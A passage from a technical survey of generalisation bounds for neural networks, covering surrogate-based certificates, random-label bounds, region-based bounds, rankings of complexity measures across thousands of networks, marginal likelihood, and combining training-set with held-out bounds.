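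Most of their surrogates came from ordinary validation methods:

- **Test set.** Train a classifier on 90% of the labelled data and compute its ceiling from the other 10%.
- **Cross-validation.** Do this ten times, holding out a different tenth each time. The surrogate picks one of the ten classifiers at random for every prediction, so its ceiling is the average of the ten ceilings.
- **Bagging.** Draw ten samples with replacement, each as large as the labelled set. Each sample contains about 63% of the distinct examples, and the other 37% serve to test the classifier trained on it.

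The next table shows results for the test-set surrogate, with support vector machines (SVMs) and decision trees as learning algorithms.

| Dataset and algorithm | Target's error | Ceiling on surrogate | Ceiling on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SVM | 1.65% | 2.09% | 2.84% |
| Letter recognition, SVM | 2.02% | 3.04% | 4.44% |
| Letter recognition, decision tree | 11.88% | 14.29% | 26.81% |
| Forest cover type, decision tree | 5.45% | 5.91% | 11.98% |

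On MNIST, the transfer from surrogate to target added 0.75 points to the bound. For the decision tree on letter recognition it added 12.5 points, although the surrogate's measured error (12.50%) was close to the target's. Two trees grown from slightly different data can be about equally accurate and still make different mistakes, and the bound counts every disagreement as an error by the target.

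Bagging often gave the lowest error bounds on the surrogate itself because it leaves more examples for testing, but its classifiers learn from less data and so disagree more with the target. On a satellite image dataset, bagging had a lower bound than the test-set method before the transfer (10.80% against 12.16%) but a higher one after it (18.26% against 16.71%). The test-set surrogate appeared to be the best overall after the transfer. With a PAC-Bayes surrogate on a small credit dataset, the bounds on the surrogate's error and on its disagreement with the target summed to 113.74%, which is vacuous.

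In these experiments, a test-set bound using the deleted labels would have been tighter than the transferred bound. If the MNIST experiment used the standard 60,000 training images, the unlabelled set had 6,000, and a test-set bound on the target using their labels would have been about 2.1% instead of 2.84%. Kääriäinen and Langford recommend the transferred bounds when accuracy matters more than a tight guarantee and unlabelled data are available.

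### Certifying an ordinary ResNet-18

In 2026, Bazinet and colleagues applied the same inequality to neural networks, with surrogates from three of the frameworks covered earlier. Their targets were a small convolutional network for MNIST and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. They set aside 10% of each training set for validation, then used 20% of the rest, without labels, to measure disagreement. This left 43,200 labelled images for MNIST and 36,000 for CIFAR-10. The bounds hold with 99% probability, and the figures are averages over five runs.

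They built the surrogates as follows:

- **Random coreset.** A coreset is a subset of the training data that stands in for the whole. They trained a network on a random coreset and tested it on the remaining labelled images.
- **Chosen coreset.** They tried three methods that select informative examples, and also Pick-to-Learn, which adds the worst-predicted example at each step.
- **Model compression.** They trained a network on 20% of the data for MNIST or 50% for CIFAR-10, then learned a compressed update from the rest.
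- **PAC-Bayes.** They trained a network on 20% of the data for MNIST or 60–70% for CIFAR-10, then added random noise to the weights and trained on the rest.

For comparison, they computed two bounds that apply directly to the target. One depends on the weight norms, and the other is based on dividing the inputs into regions.

| Bound on the target's true error | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random coreset | 1.8% | 17.4% |
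| PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Model compression | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Pick-to-Learn | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| Best other chosen coreset | 21.5% | 81.7% |
| Regions of the input space, no surrogate | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Weight norms, no surrogate | 3.1 × 10⁸ % | 3.8 × 10²¹ % |
| *Target's test error* | *0.50%* | *5.84%* |

The random coreset gives the lowest bound because its certificate is a test-set bound. The selection ignores the content of the images, so the images left out are fresh examples for the surrogate, and the bound needs no complexity term. A coreset chosen by looking at the data needs a sample-compression bound, which includes a complexity term for the choice. If a method picks 10% of the 36,000 CIFAR-10 images this way, that bound is about 30% even if the surrogate makes no mistakes on the other images. For a random subset of the same size, also with no mistakes, the bound would be 0.014%.

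The compressed and noisy surrogates also got most of their accuracy from ordinary training on part of the data. On CIFAR-10, the compressed update took about 0.03 KB, and Bazinet and colleagues found that it improved the network marginally, if at all. This surrogate had a test error of 14.95% and a certificate of 20.15%, to which the disagreement term added 14.9 points. By the excess formula, no surrogate with that test error could have brought the bound below about 24%.

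The PAC-Bayes surrogate was more accurate, with a test error of 11.33% and a certificate of 14.04%, but the disagreement term added 14.1 points. On MNIST, this term was 2.6 points for the PAC-Bayes surrogate and 1.0 for the compressed one, although the two had similar test errors. Bazinet and colleagues attribute the difference to the randomness of the surrogate and to the sampling approximation. They estimated the average disagreement on MNIST from 2,000 draws of the weights. At a measured disagreement of 0.9%, using so few draws adds a margin of nearly a point.

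The unlabelled set can be fairly small. When they varied its size on MNIST from 108 to 10,800 images, the bound fluctuated a lot below 1,000 images and improved little above that. Even if two models never disagree on the sample, the upper limit on their true disagreement rate at δ = 0.01 is 4.2% for 108 images, 0.46% for 1,000 and 0.04% for 10,800. They suggest using one to two thousand images.

Using labels for the 9,000 images in the CIFAR-10 disagreement set would again have given a tighter bound. If the target's error on those images matched its test error of 5.84%, a test-set bound computed from the labels would have been just under 6.5%, compared with 17.4% for the best transferred bound. The transfer is therefore useful mainly when labels are hard to get and unlabelled inputs are not.

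### Training the surrogate to agree

A surrogate can also be trained to imitate the target on the unlabelled inputs. But the surrogate then depends on the same inputs used to measure its disagreement with the target, so the disagreement bound must hold simultaneously for every surrogate that training could have produced. If the surrogate is compressed, its description length enters the final bound twice, once for its own error and once for the disagreement.

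Bazinet and colleagues tried this with two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, which they had trained to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. About 500,000 reviews kept their labels, and the target labelled the rest for the surrogate. They measured error with a version of the Huber loss that ranges from 0 to 0.18.

| Target | Target's test loss | Surrogate's test loss | Bound on target |
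|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.059 |
| GPT-2 | 0.010 | 0.035 | 0.152 |

They describe both bounds as non-vacuous because both are below the maximum loss of 0.18. But a model that gives every answer a probability of one half has a loss of 0.08, so the GPT-2 bound does not show that the model is better than guessing. Their bounds on the share of wrong answers are more informative, since they are below 50% for both models.

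The disagreement bound is also useful when neither model has a certificate. Developers often round a network's weights to fewer bits to make it faster and smaller. Bazinet and colleagues rounded the weights of both language models to 4 bits and, with the better training variant for each, bounded the disagreement at about 2%. With 99% probability, the rounding therefore raises the error rate by at most about 2 percentage points, whatever the original error rate. Rounding to 2 bits greatly reduced performance.

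### Extra data with random labels

Unlabelled data can also certify a network without a surrogate. In *RATT*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021) give each unlabelled input a random label, add these examples to the correctly labelled training set, and train on the combined set. If the network fits the correct labels but not the random ones, its true error must be low.

The argument for two classes has four steps:

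1. About half of the random labels are correct by chance, and the other half are wrong. Call the second group the mislabelled examples.
2. On new inputs with wrong labels, a classifier counts as mistaken exactly when it is right. Its error there is therefore 1 minus its true error.
3. If training minimises the number of mistakes exactly, the error on the mislabelled training examples is at most the error on new mislabelled examples, apart from a sampling margin. A high error on the mislabelled training examples therefore implies a low true error.
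4. We don't know which examples are mislabelled, but we can work out the error on them. The error on the randomly labelled set is about the average of its two halves, and the error on the correct half is about the same as on the original training set.

Let q be the error on the n correctly labelled training examples and r the error on the m randomly labelled ones. With probability at least 1 − δ,

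true error ≤ q + (1 − 2r) + (√2·r + 2 + m/(2n)) · √( ln(4/δ)/m ).

With n = 40,000, m = 10,000, δ = 0.05, q = 2% and r = 48%, the three terms are 2, 4 and 5.9 points, so the bound is 11.9%. If the network memorises the random labels, r is zero and the bound exceeds 100%. No term depends on the size of the network. Garg and colleagues also prove that 1 − 2r, which measures how well the trained network fits random labels, is at most the Rademacher complexity of the model class plus a sampling margin.

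The third step holds when training exactly minimises mistakes, which is rarely feasible. Garg and colleagues prove similar results for linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on squared error, and extend them to very wide networks that behave like linear models. For practical deep networks, they need an additional assumption because ordinary training does not guarantee the third step. The figure is therefore a guarantee only if that assumption holds, and we cannot check the assumption directly without knowing which examples are mislabelled.

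The method also depends on when training stops. Networks tend to fit correct labels before random ones, so the bound is tight early in training and grows as the network starts to memorise the random labels. In the experiments, combining weight decay with a large initial learning rate slowed this memorisation. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the bound closely followed the measured accuracy.

The bound becomes much looser with more classes. For ten classes, the second term is 9 − 10r, so every point by which r falls below 90% adds ten points to the bound. The constant in the sampling margin can be as large as 23, in which case the margin alone could reach 34 points at the same sample sizes. Garg and colleagues do not recommend the method as a general replacement for held-out data. They also certify only the network trained on the mixture. A network trained without the random labels would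 need a further bound on how often the two networks disagree.

### Dividing the input space into regions

The region-based method in the table above would be simpler still if, as Than and Phan (2025) claim, it can certify an unmodified network from its training set alone. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, they computed the bound for 30 networks trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. For ResNet-18 the bound was 57.9%, against a test error of 30.2%.

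The method places 200 random points in the space of images, assigns each training image to the nearest point, and counts the images in each region. The bound is the training error plus a term that depends on these counts, the sample size and the confidence level, but not on the network. With random points, this term added 36.65 percentage points to the training error of every network. Placing the points using ImageNet's 50,000 validation images lowered it to about 26.5 percentage points. If used with their labels, the same images would give a test-set bound of about 30.6% for ResNet-18 at δ = 0.05.

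Bazinet and colleagues obtained 86.6% on MNIST and 90.6% on CIFAR-10 with this method, close to the 90% error of random guessing. Sample size explains most of the difference from ImageNet. The next table gives the added term when the images are spread evenly and the number of regions suits the sample. The last column uses Bazinet and colleagues' stricter settings, which require 99% confidence and allow for choosing the best of 24 configurations.

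| Training images | Added term, 95% confidence | Added term, 99% and 24 configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,281,167 (ImageNet) | 25 points | 37 points |
| 43,200 (MNIST) | 56 points | 85 points |
| 36,000 (CIFAR-10) | 58 points | 89 points |

The values in the last column are within two points of the bounds that Bazinet and colleagues report, even though MNIST is a much easier task than CIFAR-10. Than and Phan found the same dependence on sample size. On a news dataset of 100,000 examples, the bounds for three simple classifiers were 78–81%, while their test errors were below 3%.

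In the first version of their method, Than and Phan placed the points that define the regions by clustering the training images, but their theorem requires regions that do not depend on the training set. Bazinet and colleagues pointed this out and used the disagreement set instead, which gave almost identical values. Random points were the only valid choice without extra data, and they gave vacuous bounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The revised version uses regions chosen without the training set.

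A more serious objection is that the random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues rule out a small added term that is the same for every network. Their Inception network had a training error of 4.8% on ImageNet with random labels. Adding 36.65 points gives an upper bound of about 41% on its true error, but no classifier can have a true error below 99.9% on such labels.

We can see the mistake by splitting the generalisation gap into two parts. The first is the difference between the share of training images in each region and the region's true probability. A bound on this part can hold for every network at once, because the shares do not depend on the network. The second is the difference between the network's training error and its true error within each region. The proof treats the training images in a region as independent draws even after we know which network training produced. This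 is correct for a network fixed in advance, but a trained network depends on those images and may have memorised them.

For a network fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality would add only about 0.1 points with 1.28 million images. For a trained network, the second part is the original generalisation problem, confined to smaller regions. The ImageNet figures were higher than the test errors of all 30 networks, but this observation about those networks does not make the figures guarantees.

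## Complexity measures used to rank models

A complexity term that is far too large to give a useful bound may still rank trained networks correctly. Researchers call any number used for such ranking a complexity measure, whether it comes from a bound or from observation, and higher values should go with larger generalisation gaps. In most of the studies below, every network has a training error close to zero, so ranking by gap is nearly the same as ranking by true error.

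### Rank correlation on four networks

Kendall's rank correlation, τ, compares every pair of models. It is the number of pairs that the measure puts in the right order, minus the number it puts in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs. Here are four invented networks:

| Network | Layers | Learning rate | Gap | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | low | 20% | 50 |
| B | 2 | high | 18% | 60 |
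| C | 8 | low | 10% | 20 |
| D | 8 | high | 8% | 30 |

The measure correctly orders the four pairs that combine a shallow network with a deep one, but it gets the order wrong for A–B and C–D, which differ only in learning rate. So τ is (4 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.33, and the positive value comes entirely from the pairs that differ in depth.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* therefore adds a second score, Ψ, which is τ computed within groups of networks that differ in a single hyperparameter (a setting chosen before training), then averaged over all hyperparameters. In the example, τ is 1 for depth and −1 for learning rate, so Ψ is 0. On the networks in that study, a measure that used only the depth and was otherwise random would reach a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of 0.11.

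Ψ is still an average, so it can be high even when a measure fails on one hyperparameter. With seven hyperparameters, a measure that is always right about six and always wrong about the seventh has a Ψ of 5/7, or about 0.71.

### Ten thousand networks

The same study tested more than 40 measures on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. It varied batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser, with three values for each, giving 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Five repetitions and a further run on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. Every network trained until it reached the same training loss, because differences in that loss would otherwise have predicted the generalisation gap on their own.

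The table gives the scores for some of the measures on CIFAR-10.

| Measure | Only dropout changes | Only depth changes | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.00 | −0.91 | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.76 | −0.91 | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance from initial weights | −0.83 | 0.53 | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Path norm | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
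| Sharpness bound | −0.36 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| *True gap plus random noise of 2 points* | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The path norm is the square root of a sum over all paths from input to output, where each path contributes the product of its squared weights. Sharpness measures how easily changes to the weights raise training error. Here it is the inverse of the largest change that keeps training error at or below 10%, and the best version scales the change to the size of each weight.

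The spectral-norm bound and the number of weights had negative scores, so networks with higher values of these measures tended to have smaller gaps. Reversing the spectral-norm ranking would give a fairly useful one, but the theory behind the bound predicts the opposite order. Sharpness relative to weight size had the highest Ψ of all the measures, even above the true gap with noise added. But its τ was much lower than the noisy gap's, so it was worse at comparing networks that differ in several settings at once.

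The study also tested how much a measure adds when some of the hyperparameters are already known. Conditional mutual information is the share of the remaining uncertainty about which of two networks has the larger gap that we remove by learning which has the higher measure. The study computed it for every choice of up to two known hyperparameters and kept the lowest value. The best measure, again sharpness relative to weight size, scored 0.054, the same share that a guess right about 64% of the time would remove.

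### From the average to the worst case

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objects to the averaging. The paper argues that a theory of generalisation should predict well in every setting it is meant to cover, so its score should be its worst result across those settings.

One study compared 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using pairs of settings that differed in only one of learning rate, width, depth, training set size or dataset. It trained ten networks per setting with different random seeds, formed all 100 pairs with one network from each setting, and recorded the share that the measure put in the wrong order. A Ψ of 0.52 corresponds to an average of 24% of pairs in the wrong order. The study discarded comparisons in which the difference between the generalisation gaps was within the noise. For width, this left only 328 of 4,000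 comparisons, because networks of different widths generalised about equally well.

For every one of the 24 measures, there was at least one comparison in which it was wrong for all pairs of seeds. The worst-case score is severe, since a measure that fails in one comparison out of a thousand scores the same as one that always fails. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore used it to find out where each measure breaks down:

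- **Training set size.** Most measures correctly predicted that more data reduces the gap. Some based on products of weight norms rose with more data instead, mostly in shallow, narrow networks.
- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did better than the others.
- **Depth.** Many measures were wrong in most comparisons. One PAC-Bayes measure of flatness did well when depth went from three to four layers, and was always wrong when it went from four to five. Nearly all its failures were on CIFAR-10.
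- **Width.** Every measure had a worst case close to 100% wrong, although some PAC-Bayes measures were reliable in a large share of the comparisons.

On SVHN alone, some measures were reliable in about 90% of the comparisons. The path norm and the flatness measures had good average scores in both studies, and the spectral measures had poor ones.

### A competition with hidden networks

A measure can also look good because its inventors tuned it on the networks used to test it. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest designed to prevent this. Each entrant submitted a program that took a trained network and its training data and returned a number, which was meant to be larger for networks with larger generalisation gaps. The organisers ran the programs on networks the entrants had not seen.

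The competition had eight tasks, each a family of image classifiers trained on one dataset. Entrants could download two of them and get daily scores on another two, but only the last four decided the winners. The program had no information about which optimiser or dropout rate had been used to train a network. Networks with the same architecture and perfect training accuracy sometimes differed by up to 20 points in test accuracy. The score was the conditional mutual information described above.

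Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe the winning entry, which used no generalisation bound. One of the measures it used was the Davies–Bouldin index, computed on the activations of a hidden layer. The index divides the spread within each class by the distance between classes, so it is low when images of the same class lie close together relative to the distance between classes.

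The other ingredient was the network's error on blended images. The program mixes two training images with the same label and checks whether the network gives the mixture that label. A network that has memorised a wrongly labelled image is likely to get its blends wrong, so the error also rises with the share of wrong labels in the training set. This comes close to measuring held-out error, but the blends are made from training images, so they can't test the network on kinds of images that are missing from the training set.

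Researchers have also tested margins on these networks, where the margin is the distance from an example to the nearest point at which the network's answer changes. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, found that a large margin often does not go with a small error. A modified margin that takes into account an approximation of the region where real data lie generally predicted the generalisation gap better than other margin measures. It also outperformed other recent measures on the competition's networks. Those networks have at most 12 layers and classify very small images, so the result may not extend to larger models.

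### The latest tests

Zhang and Louis checked whether measures stay stable under changes that hardly affect the test error. They trained a ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST with growing amounts of data. When they used the optimiser SGD with momentum, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as data were added. When they used another optimiser, Adam, at the same learning rate, the path norm was around 0.1 and did not fall steadily. Reducing Adam's learning rate tenfold raised it above 100,000. The test error barely changed between the three versions.

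They also scored many measures on how much each varies between networks with nearly the same test error. Path norms, spectral measures and standard PAC-Bayes measures varied a lot. Parameter counts were stable, but only because they do not depend on training, so a stable measure can still be useless for ranking.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, suspected that earlier studies lost information by combining sharpness and complexity into a single number, so they kept the two separate. A network that is lower than another on both should have the smaller generalisation gap, and the contradiction rate is the share of such pairs in which it does not. They varied the hyperparameters within each type of network and kept only the well-trained networks.

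The results depended on how each factor was measured. Sharpness worked much better when it was measured by changing each weight by random amounts of about half its size than when it was measured by the curvature of the loss at the trained weights. For a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation (layers that rescale the signals inside a network), this reduced the contradiction rate from 49.5% to 3.4% when sharpness was paired with the norm of the weights. The second factor was either the norm of the weights or a function norm, which measures the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs. The next table uses the random-change measure of sharpness throughout.

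| Networks compared | With norm of weights | With function norm |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-18 without batch normalisation | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| Four architectures pooled | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| Eight groups with different architectures and optimisers, pooled | 27.0% | 6.6% |
| WideResNet without batch normalisation | 40.0% | 31.3% |

These rates are much better than the earlier scores suggest, except for the WideResNet, for which none of their 16 pairs of measures worked well. However, the contradiction rate leaves out every pair in which one network is sharper and the other more complex, and a user has to rank those too. Cheng and colleagues also measured the gap in loss, not in classification error. If we double all of a network's outputs, it makes the same mistakes more confidently, so its loss on them roughly doubles, and so does the function norm. This direct link may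 explain part of the norm's success, and the norm may predict the error rate less well.

### Learning to predict the gap

One can train a second network to predict the generalisation gap instead of designing a measure by hand. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2020) call this Neural Complexity in *Neural Complexity Measures*. The second network receives labelled training examples, further unlabelled inputs, and the model's outputs on both. It learns from models whose gaps have been measured using held-out labels.

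These models can come from many related tasks. With only one dataset, we can split it at random many times, train a model on one part of each split, and measure its gap on the other. The predictor then estimates the gap of a model trained on the full set. This method still needs held-out labels, although the final model can train on all of them.

In a toy problem, where each task was to fit a sine wave from ten points, the predictions explained 96% of the variation in the true generalisation gaps. They stayed accurate for models trained with other learning rates and activation functions, but got worse for models much larger than those the predictor had learned from.

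Lee and colleagues also give a form of guarantee. Suppose we have n further models of the same kind, and in m of them the true gap exceeded the prediction by more than ε. Then, for a new model of that kind, the gap is at most the prediction plus ε with probability at least

1 − m/n − 2·√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

With 1,000 models, 20 of which exceeded the margin, and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed probability that a new model stays within the margin is about 89%. The predictor must not have learned from these 1,000 models, which serve as its held-out set. The new model must also come from the same distribution of tasks and training methods, so the guarantee doesn't cover a new kind of network or dataset. The method also needs unlabelled inputs besides the training set, which Lee and colleagues count as a limitation.

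### Stopping without a validation set

People often use validation data to decide when to stop training, since error on new data can start to rise while training error is still falling. *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues, 2017) replaces this check with a test on the gradient, which the optimiser uses to adjust each weight to reduce the loss.

The training set is a random sample, so the gradient computed from it is a noisy estimate of the gradient on the whole distribution. For weight k, let gₖ be the average gradient over the M training examples, and sₖ the variance of the gradient between examples. The noise in gₖ then has variance sₖ/M. If sₖ is 4 and M is 10,000, its standard deviation is 0.02. A gradient of 0.1 is well above the noise, while a gradient of 0.01 could easily arise by chance even if the true gradient were zero. With D weights, the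 rule is to stop when

(M/D) · Σₖ gₖ²/sₖ < 1,

that is, when the gradients are on average no larger than the noise. Optimisers usually compute gradients on small batches, and M is then the batch size. Estimating the variances makes the backward pass, the step that computes the gradients, about 25% more expensive.

On a small breast cancer dataset, the validation loss of a logistic regression fell throughout training and so gave no stopping point, but the gradient rule gave one. The rule treats all weights as independent and assumes that they converge at about the same speed. Layers of a neural network often converge at different speeds, and for their multi-layer network Mahsereci and colleagues applied the rule to groups of weights separately. The rule only picks when to stop a single training run. It doesn't estimate the resulting network's error or compare that network with another.

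### The marginal likelihood

In Bayesian statistics, one can choose between models without held-out data by picking the one with the highest marginal likelihood. This is the probability a model assigns to the training labels, averaged over its prior.

For classifiers, this quantity is closely related to the PAC-Bayes bound. Let P be the probability that a network with random weights labels all n training examples correctly. If the posterior is the prior restricted to networks that do so, its KL divergence from the prior is exactly ln(1/P). For n = 10,000, P = e^(−500) and δ = 0.05, the PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the true error of a network drawn from this posterior at 5.0%. With two classes and random labels, P is typically at most about 2^(−10,000), and the bound is 50%, which is the error rate of random guessing.

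Zhang and Louis found that this bound ordered MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly by difficulty and tracked how error falls with more data. The bound doesn't depend on the optimiser, so it can't rank two training runs of the same network. They computed P with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes very wide networks, so the result is an estimate of an ordinary trained network's error, not a guaranteed upper limit on it.

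The marginal likelihood also equals a product of predictions. By the rules of probability,

ln p(y₁, …, yₙ) = ln p(y₁) + ln p(y₂ | y₁) + … + ln p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Each term scores the prediction of one example after learning from those before it, so a model that learns quickly scores well. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* uses this to estimate the marginal likelihood from the losses recorded during training, and derives similar estimators that rank neural networks by training speed. In the study of 10,000 networks, however, those that took fewer steps to reach a moderately low loss tended to have larger gaps (Ψ was −0.28 for the number of steps). That comparison included changes in dropout, which can both slow training and reduce the gap.

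The early terms of the sum can make the marginal likelihood favour the wrong model. Suppose we have 100 measurements with an average of 0.3 and a noise variance of 1. Model A assumes that the true mean is zero. Model B gives the mean a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1,000. After 100 measurements, B predicts new ones better, because its estimate of the mean is now close to 0.3. Yet A's marginal likelihood is about 110 times as high, mainly because B's first prediction spreads probability over thousands of possible values. A prior ten times as wide would make B's marginal likelihood ten times lower and leave its later predictions almost unchanged.

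Sanae Lotfi and colleagues proposed the conditional marginal likelihood in 2022 to deal with this problem. It leaves out the first terms of the sum and scores only the predictions made after the model has learned from some of the data. If we leave out the first 50 measurements, and their average is also 0.3, B's score is nearly seven times A's, and the width of the prior no longer matters.

Like hold-out, the corrected version trains on the first part of the data and scores predictions on the rest, but it adds each example to the training set after predicting it. The score depends on the order of the examples, so one would normally average over several orders. Exact Bayesian updating is not feasible for a neural network, so any practical version has to approximate it.

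### Does a good ranking explain generalisation?

Held-out error ranks networks very well but does not explain why one is better than another, so ranking networks well is not enough to show that a measure explains generalisation. A hyperparameter may change both the measure and the generalisation gap, making them correlated even though neither affects the other.

Dziugaite and colleagues use support vector machines as an example. The algorithm picks the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. One valid error bound is proportional to the length of this vector, and the length may follow the error closely across datasets. But if we multiply the weights by ten after training, the bound becomes ten times as large while every prediction stays the same. The length is a result of how hard the data were to separate, and changing it directly has no effect on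 the error.

The same test works on neural networks. In networks with normalisation layers, the size of many weights does not affect the output. Zhang and Louis prove that training such a network at a fixed learning rate with weight decay gives the same function at every step as a matched run whose learning rate grows exponentially. The weights in the two runs can differ in size by orders of magnitude, so a measure that depends on their raw size can give very different values for networks with identical errors.

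Measures based on a network's outputs pass this test, but that doesn't prove that they cause good generalisation. A more direct test is to penalise the measure during training and see whether the gap shrinks, though this can wrongly reject a measure or wrongly support one. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* points out that the penalty may make the network harder to train, or that the optimiser may already be keeping the measure low. Cheng and colleagues add that weight decay often improves test performance even though the weight norm is not always a reliable measure.

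Neural Complexity trains a neural network to predict a model's generalisation gap. It trains models to reduce the predicted gap, then trains the predictor on the gaps that result. On CIFAR-10 this raised test accuracy from 79.8% to 81.2%. Because the predictor is a neural network, even if reducing the predicted gap reduces the actual gap, we still do not know which property of the model is responsible for the change.

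A measure that only tracks the hyperparameters may be good enough for choosing between networks trained with a familiar recipe. But some measures that had worked well stopped doing so after a change of optimiser or an increase from four layers to five. The only way to find out whether a recipe has changed too much is to measure the held-out error of some networks trained in the new way.

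## When a bound does better than a held-out set

Holding out a fifth of a few hundred labelled examples can make the model noticeably worse, though setting some aside hardly matters when there are a million. A training-set bound lets the model train on every example but adds a complexity term. Whether it gives a lower ceiling on true error than a held-out set depends on the number of labelled examples, how briefly we can describe the trained model, and how much worse the model would be if trained on fewer examples.

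### Where the two bounds cross

Suppose we have N labelled examples. If we hold out h of them, Hoeffding's bound is

true error ≤ held-out error + √( ln(1/δ) / (2h) ).

If we train on all N, the description-length bound for a b-bit model is

true error ≤ training error + √( (b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2N) ).

The two margins are equal when

h/N = ln(1/δ) / (b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)).

The test set that gives the same margin as the bound is a fixed share of the training set, whatever the value of N. At δ = 0.05 this share is 17.8% for a model described in 20 bits, 4.5% for 91 bits and 0.4% for 1,000 bits. With 1,344 training examples, the bound for a 1,000-bit model therefore has the same margin as a test set of about six examples.

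The two bounds also add their margins to different errors. With N = 1,000, holding out 200 examples gives a margin of 8.7 percentage points, while a 91-bit description of a model trained on all 1,000 gives 18.2. The training-set bound is therefore lower only if the 91-bit model's training error is more than 9.5 points below the held-out error of a model trained on 800 examples. This can happen when the last few examples matter a great deal, as in the parity problem of Kearns and colleagues, where hold-out fails once too few training examples remain to identify the rule.

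### Guarantees from thirty examples

With very little data, small terms in a bound matter. The PAC-Bayes theorem has ln(2√n/δ) in its numerator, while a test-set bound has only ln(1/δ). For n = 30, δ = 0.1, no training errors and a posterior equal to the prior, the extra ln(2√n) raises the bound from 7.4% to 14.5%.

Foong and colleagues asked how much of this excess a better theorem could remove. The usual proof measures the distance between training error and true error with the binary KL divergence, but it works for any convex function of the two errors. They proved that no such function, chosen before seeing the data, can give a tighter bound on average than the KL formula without its ln(2√n) term. They left open whether that shortened formula is a valid bound. Even if it is, it reduces to the KL test-set bound when the posterior equals the prior. The KL test-set bound is looser than the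 exact binomial bound. For one error in 18 test examples at δ = 0.1, the KL bound is 24.4% and the binomial bound is 19.9%.

They then measured how close PAC-Bayes can come in practice. Each task was to classify points on a line, with labels given by the sign of a random smooth curve. They trained neural networks on 80,000 such tasks to turn a small dataset into a predictor. Each type of bound had its own networks, trained to make that bound as low as possible. They then compared the average bounds on 1,024 new tasks, using different splits of the data.

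The best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly lower than any KL test-set bound. The binomial test-set bound was lower still, and its best split used 12 of the 30 examples for training and 18 for testing. The resulting predictor had roughly twice the true error of the PAC-Bayes predictor at the same split, because the PAC-Bayes predictor could learn from all 30. In this experiment, PAC-Bayes was therefore the better choice for someone who needed the best predictor rather than the lowest guaranteed ceiling on error. Both methods look better here than they would in practice, because they could practise on 80,000 similar tasks, which someone with a single dataset of 30 examples would not have.

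### Using both bounds at once

We don't have to choose between the two kinds of bound. The simplest combination gives each a failure probability of δ/2 and reports the lower ceiling. Langford (2002), in *Combining Train Set and Test Set Bounds*, describes a better one, which can be lower than either bound alone:

1. Pick a candidate value p for the true error.
2. Find the smallest δ at which the held-out bound would rule out p, and call it a. Do the same for the training-set bound and call the result b.
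3. Rule out p if a × b is at most a threshold t.
4. Report the largest p that survives.

In the worst case, a and b behave like independent random numbers distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The probability that their product is at most t is then t(1 − ln t), which equals 0.1 for t ≈ 0.0204. If a and b are both 0.14, neither bound alone rules out p at δ = 0.1, but the combination does. If the training-set bound is useless, b is 1, and ruling out p requires a to be at most about 0.02 instead of 0.1. For 200 test examples without an error, this raises the upper bound on the error rate from 1.1% to 1.9%.

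Langford tried this on 13 small public datasets with decision trees, at δ = 0.1. The held-out bounds used 20% of the data, the training-set bounds used all of it, and the combined bounds used an 80/20 split. The table shows results for five of the datasets and includes the most elaborate of three training-set bounds.

| Dataset | Examples | Training-set bound | Held-out bound | Combined bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
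| Shuttle landings | 15 | 80.5% | 96.5% | 77.8% |
| Patients after surgery | 90 | 47.5% | 67.1% | 45.0% |
| Votes in Congress | 435 | 9.7% | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 26.9% | 14.1% | 12.9% |
| Nursery schools | 12,960 | 9.3% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

Langford concludes that training-set bounds are better below 100 examples, and that held-out bounds are usually better between 100 and 1,000 and clearly better above 1,000. The evidence for the smallest datasets is weak. Most of the bounds there are above 50%, so a training-set bound of 80.5% is better than a held-out bound of 96.5% but no more useful. For one dataset of 32 examples, the published training-set bound is 5.1%, which cannot be right, since even a rule fixed in advance that made no mistakes would have a bound of 6.9%.

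The combined bound in the table was lower than the held-out bound on six datasets, equal on two and higher on five. It was never more than 2.6 points higher, so using it risks little, but the gains on large datasets were small.

### A safety judge adapted with 80 bits

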